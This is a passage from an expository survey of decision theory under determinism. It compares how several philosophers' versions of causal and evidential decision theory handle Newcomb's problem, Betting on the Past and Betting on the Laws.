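Crossing out cells doesn't solve Betting on the Laws. You can endorse L or deny it whether L is true or false, so every cell stays, and the small miracle still makes L false when you suppose that you act otherwise. In their later paper, Williamson and Sandgren therefore change the counterfactuals so that L has the same truth value whichever act you suppose. They offer two ways to do this.

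One repair uses impossible worlds, which the philosopher Daniel Nolan had already proposed for counterfactuals. Suppose that the past and the laws stated by L determine that you endorse L. No possible world has the same past and laws but has you deny L, so Williamson and Sandgren evaluate the denial at an impossible world that does. L is true there, so your denial is wrong, and you should endorse L if you think it more likely than not.

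An impossible world could contain anything, so a theory that uses such worlds must limit which ones count as close to ours. Nolan compares a world where every statement is true with one just like ours except that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle. The Hobbes world is much closer to ours. Williamson and Sandgren likewise allow the one impossibility that lets you act differently and keep others to a minimum. Otherwise, the closest world where you deny L might be one where you also endorse L and win anyway.

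Their other method still uses possible worlds but interprets the bet as being about this one. Scientists who debate L want to know whether *this* world obeys it. If it does, then "this world obeys L" stays true even when we imagine another world where a miracle occurs, because "this world" still refers to ours. Philosophers call a phrase that keeps its reference in this way a rigid designator.

A critic can stipulate that the bet is about whichever world would result from your act. Williamson and Sandgren answer that your act would then affect which dependency hypothesis is true, and that no coherent decision problem has this feature. So they too make a version of Joyce's move, but for a much narrower class of cases.

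Holding the laws fixed also isn't enough for Suzie, since Bet 1 still dominates if X stays fixed. Another of their examples shows the problem more starkly. Someone offers you a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. If the truth about what you actually do stays fixed while you compare acts, and q is your probability of taking the bet, CDT values taking it at

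−$10 × q + $100 × (1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is below about 91%, so CDT recommends a bet that nobody could win. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine the law-abiding theory with Selective CDT, which leaves the $100 out of the calculation. The combined theory gives the popular answers about Newcomb's problem, the past and the laws. Kment objects that it needs two unrelated repairs to do so, and it still gets the bet with the coin wrong.

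Gallow also rejects the choice between a miracle and a different past. He defends a causal reading of counterfactuals on which, if you had acted otherwise, the laws would still have held and the early universe would have been the same. Both statements sound right, since your act has no effect on the laws or the early universe. But under determinism, the laws and the state of the early universe together entail that you acted as you did. Anyone who accepts both statements must therefore either allow impossible worlds or deny that we can combine the statements to conclude that, if you had acted otherwise, you would not have acted otherwise.

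If CDT uses counterfactuals of this kind, the scientist endorses L and a Newcomb chooser takes both boxes, but Suzie takes Bet 1 because X would have been the same whatever she did and nothing removes the impossible $10. A causalist who thinks Bet 1 is correct may consider this the most faithful version of the theory, but anyone who wants Suzie to win her dollar must add something to it.

### Let the past differ instead

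Cian Dorr, who described the case of Frank's glass of water, thinks we should give up the assumption that the past would have been exactly the same if we had acted otherwise. If Suzie had acted otherwise, on his view, our laws would still have held throughout and the visible past would have been the same, but its microscopic details would have been different. CDT then needs no new formula. If Suzie raised her hand, the past would have been one that leads to raising it, so X would be false and she would lose $1, whereas she would win $1 if she lowered it. The scientist endorses L because it stays true whatever she writes. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, you take both boxes because the money in the opaque box is part of the visible past.

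These are the popular answers, and they need neither miracles nor impossible worlds. It still sounds odd to say that if you had dropped a cup, the early universe would have been different. Dorr replies that the differences are tiny and very specific. Hardly anyone cares about the exact arrangement of atoms long ago, whereas people like Frank devote their careers to the laws.

Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is certain of determinism, has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular exact state, and has to endorse or deny the claim that it was. As in Schwarz's mirror image of Betting on the Laws, letting the past vary can lead CDT to recommend the denial, even though she is almost sure that the claim is true. They remark that a scientist who loses money this way will get little comfort from knowing that her counterfactuals fit ordinary speech. Dorr could object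 that such a bet is far-fetched, but Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too.

One possible repair is to hold fixed whatever the bet is about, which is close to the idea behind McNamara's theory. He starts with an ordinary example in which Fred was on the edge of a roof and stepped back. You say that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Your friend replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Neither of you seems to have said anything false, because the conversation has changed what you hold fixed.

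McNamara sets aside the remark about the net because it doesn't describe what jumping would cause. But he thinks that counterfactuals about effects also depend on context, and that CDT goes wrong by ignoring this. For example, he thinks you should accept a bet that wins $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and loses $1 if they don't. Accepting it is like taking free money. Counterfactuals give this result only if the relevant past varies with your choice, whereas in Betting on the Laws, L has to stay true. McNamara's theory gives the popular answers in both of Ahmed's cases and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

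Elga's proof doesn't cover a theory of this kind, and Elga mentioned the approach as worth exploring. But we might choose the context to fit the answer we already prefer, so to guide anyone, the theory needs a rule that determines the context from the decision problem alone. Such a rule is hardest to find when your winnings depend on the past and the laws together, as in Schwarz's combined case, because we can't hold both fixed.

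### Assume that the act is open to you

Kment thinks causalists have misunderstood why causes matter. In Kment's example, you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses one today. Yours disappears at 8 p.m., and you are certain Mary will press hers soon afterwards. You will cause the improvement if you press yours, and otherwise Mary will. You don't care who causes it, so you have no reason to press. Kment concludes that you should ask how each act would turn out, rather than simply look for the act most likely to cause a good result. In asking this, you should hold fixed all the facts your decision doesn't affect, including the past, the laws of nature and what Mary will do.

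This question has an answer only if the act is compatible with those facts, and in a deterministic world only one act is. Causalists usually turn to the closest world where the act happens, even if it breaks a law. Kment instead assumes, for each act in turn, that it is compatible with the facts:

U(A) = Σ P(b | A is open) × u(A, b)

Here b is a complete account of everything your decision doesn't affect, and A is open if it is compatible with b. Suzie is certain of determinism, so Bet 1 is open only if the past leads to it, and in that case X is false. So Bet 1 is worth −$1 and, by the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1. The bet with the coin also gets the right values, 40 cents for raising her hand and 60 cents for lowering it.

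If you are certain that the facts determine your act, an act is open exactly when you will do it, and the formula gives the same values as EDT. If you are certain that they don't, every act is open, and the formula gives the same values as CDT. If you are uncertain, the value is a weighted average of the EDT and CDT values.

What you should do in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on whether you believe in determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Under determinism, Kment's formula gives a value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If nothing determines your choice, it gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

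Now suppose you think determinism 50% likely and, whether or not it is true, you are equally likely to take one box or both. Assuming that one box is open makes determinism less likely, because under determinism it is open only half the time:

P(determinism | one box is open) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

The same holds for taking both boxes. Taking one box is then worth about $663,000, and taking both about $338,000. Taking one box is worth more once your confidence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%. A causalist who adopts Kment's rule can rarely justify taking both boxes unless she is almost certain that determinism is false.

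The advice also changes abruptly, which Kment discusses as an objection. Suppose you are certain that the facts leave your choice open but give one of the two acts a 99.99% chance. The advice is to take both boxes, and it stays the same at any higher chance short of certainty. Once you believe that the facts settle your choice completely, taking one box becomes better by $979,000. Kment replies that the relevant probability jumps too. Assuming that taking one box is open to you, the chance of a full box goes from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump in the advice, but anyone who found that jump implausible can find the jump in the probability just as implausible.

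Kment's rule has an unexpected cost in Betting on the Laws too. In one of his examples, there are three possibilities:

| | Probability | Is endorsing L open? | Is denying L open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and determines that you deny it | 60% | No | Yes |
| L is true and determines that you endorse it | 10% | Yes | No |
| L is false and your act is undetermined | 30% | Yes | Yes |

L is 70% likely to be true. But if endorsing L is open to you, the probability that it is true is 10/40, or 25%. If denying L is open to you, the probability that it is false is 30/90, or 33%. Denying L is therefore more likely to be correct than endorsing it, so you should deny L even though it is probably true. Kment accepts this conclusion, because each act has to be judged using only the possibilities in which it is open to you.

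The result doesn't depend on his unusual figures. Suppose you are equally likely to endorse or deny L, whether or not it is true, and your act is undetermined if L is false. If you are 60% confident in L, Kment's formula assigns 0.43 to endorsing and 0.57 to denying. It favours endorsing only if you are more than two-thirds confident in L. The formula does much better than CDT with small miracles, but it still sometimes recommends denying a law you think is more likely true than false.

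### Let your beliefs move as you decide

Fusco keeps CDT's formula but questions when to apply it. She treats a deterministic theory, D, as a predictor that forecasts what you will do from the exact initial conditions. You may be confident that D is true without knowing what it forecasts. As you lean towards an act, you become more confident that D forecast it, so your probabilities change before you have finished deciding.

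In Fusco's main example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go. Going is worth more once you are more than 40% sure that you will go. If you start out 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. Under the rules that Skyrms studied, you move towards whichever act currently looks better, so you stay and collect $10. Fusco also allows you to go to Secaucus, because she considers an act permissible if no alternative looks better as you become certain that you will do it.

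She uses this to answer Elga. You may start with the same beliefs in Betting on the Laws and in Newcomb on the Past, but the prizes are different, so your beliefs can move in different directions. By the time you act, you are no longer using the same probabilities in both cases, and Elga's proof assumes that you are.

Someone could insist that you face both bets at once, by raising or lowering the same hand. Fusco answers that this is one new problem in which the prizes add up. If you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down and $2,000 for being right about D, keeping it down no longer dominates, and CDT lets you raise it. If being right about D is worth only $100, you keep it down and take the $1,000.

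Fusco's reply shows that the proof doesn't rule out CDT giving both popular answers, but not that CDT gives them. If supposing an act allows small miracles, denying D beats endorsing it by the probability that D is false, however sure you are that you will endorse it. If the laws stay fixed and you are confident in D, raising your hand is better in Newcomb on the Past, however sure you are that you will keep it down. Fusco therefore needs a way of supposing acts that gives both verdicts once your beliefs about your own act have shifted. She deliberately says little about how supposing works, and doesn't choose whether to suppose a different past or different laws.

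### Replace CDT with EDT

Ahmed thinks causalists should stop repairing their theory. EDT recommends taking Bet 2 and endorsing L, and it doesn't need miracles, impossible worlds or contexts to do so. It also handles Kment's coin. Even on Kment's rule, anyone certain of determinism should follow EDT. They then also inherit EDT's problems, such as having to rely on the tickle defence in the smoking lesion case.

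The main objection to Ahmed's conclusion rests on a case that doesn't involve determinism. EDT recommends taking one box even when the forecast depends on a gene and taking both would pay $1,000 more whatever the gene is. A causalist can reject that recommendation and still agree with EDT about Suzie, on the ground that the attractive outcome of Bet 1 is impossible. In the gene case every outcome is possible, and the only reason against taking both boxes is that doing so is evidence of a smaller payoff. Ahmed's best reply is that nobody has yet turned this difference into a rule that doesn't have problems of its own.

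### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the theory's defenders themselves give, and "follows" marks one that follows from their rule. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is fallible throughout.

| View | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with small miracles | Both boxes (stated) | Defect (stated) | Bet 1 (follows) | Deny L (follows) |
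| Joyce | Both boxes (stated) | No real choice (follows) | No real choice, or Bet 1 if determinism is in doubt (stated) | Unclear |
| Sandgren and Williamson, Selective CDT | Both boxes (stated) | Unclear | Bet 2 (stated) | Deny L (follows) |
| Williamson and Sandgren, law-abiding CDT alone | Both boxes (follows) | Defect (follows) | Bet 1 (stated) | Endorse L (stated) |
| Their two theories combined | Both boxes (follows) | Unclear | Bet 2 (stated) | Endorse L (stated) |
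| Gallow's counterfactuals in CDT | Both boxes (follows) | Defect (follows) | Bet 1 (follows) | Endorse L (follows) |
| Dorr's counterfactuals in CDT | Both boxes (follows) | Defect (follows) | Bet 2 (follows) | Endorse L (follows) |
| McNamara | Both boxes (stated) | Unclear | Bet 2 (stated) | Endorse L (stated) |
| Kment | Depends on your belief in determinism (stated) | Cooperate (follows) | Bet 2 (stated) | Endorse L in some versions (stated) |
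| Fusco | Both boxes (stated) | Defect (follows) | Bet 1 (follows) | Endorse L (stated) |
| Ahmed, using EDT | One box (stated) | Cooperate (follows) | Bet 2 (stated) | Endorse L (stated) |

With an exact copy, Selective CDT has you cross out the cells where you and the copy choose differently only if a mismatch would break a law of nature. If a mismatch would just show that one computer had malfunctioned, you keep those cells and defect. On Dorr's view, you defect because a few molecules in a different place could make your machine press the other button while the copy's machine carries on as before. Under Kment's rule, you follow EDT and cooperate because you are certain that your program and its inputs determine your choice. By Joyce's test, you have no real choice, because "the copy cooperates" settles what you do. McNamara's answer depends on whether the context holds the copy's choice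 fixed.

You settle something, in a weak sense, if it would have been different had you acted differently. On the small-miracles view, you settle whether the laws hold, which hardly anyone wants to accept. On Dorr's view, you settle the exact microscopic past but neither the laws nor the visible past. McNamara has to accept that you settle the past in Suzie's case, though not necessarily in others. With Gallow's counterfactuals, or Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds, you settle neither the past nor the laws.

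Choosing Bet 2 doesn't commit anyone to the view that we control the past, even in this weak sense. Selective CDT, Kment's rule and EDT all assign X a different probability for each bet, but for different reasons. Sandgren and Williamson do so because the laws exclude some outcomes, Kment because he assumes that the act is open, and Ahmed because the act is evidence about X. None of them has to claim that X would have been different if Suzie had chosen differently. Fusco locates the agent's power in the agent's own beliefs. Even if one of your acts is impossible, you can still decide which act you have good reason to think is impossible.

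A view can also allow control over the past but not over a copy, or the other way round. On Dorr's view, you settle where some molecules were yesterday but not what your copy does in its distant room. Leslie held that you can ensure what your replica does but not the earlier facts that made the two of you alike.
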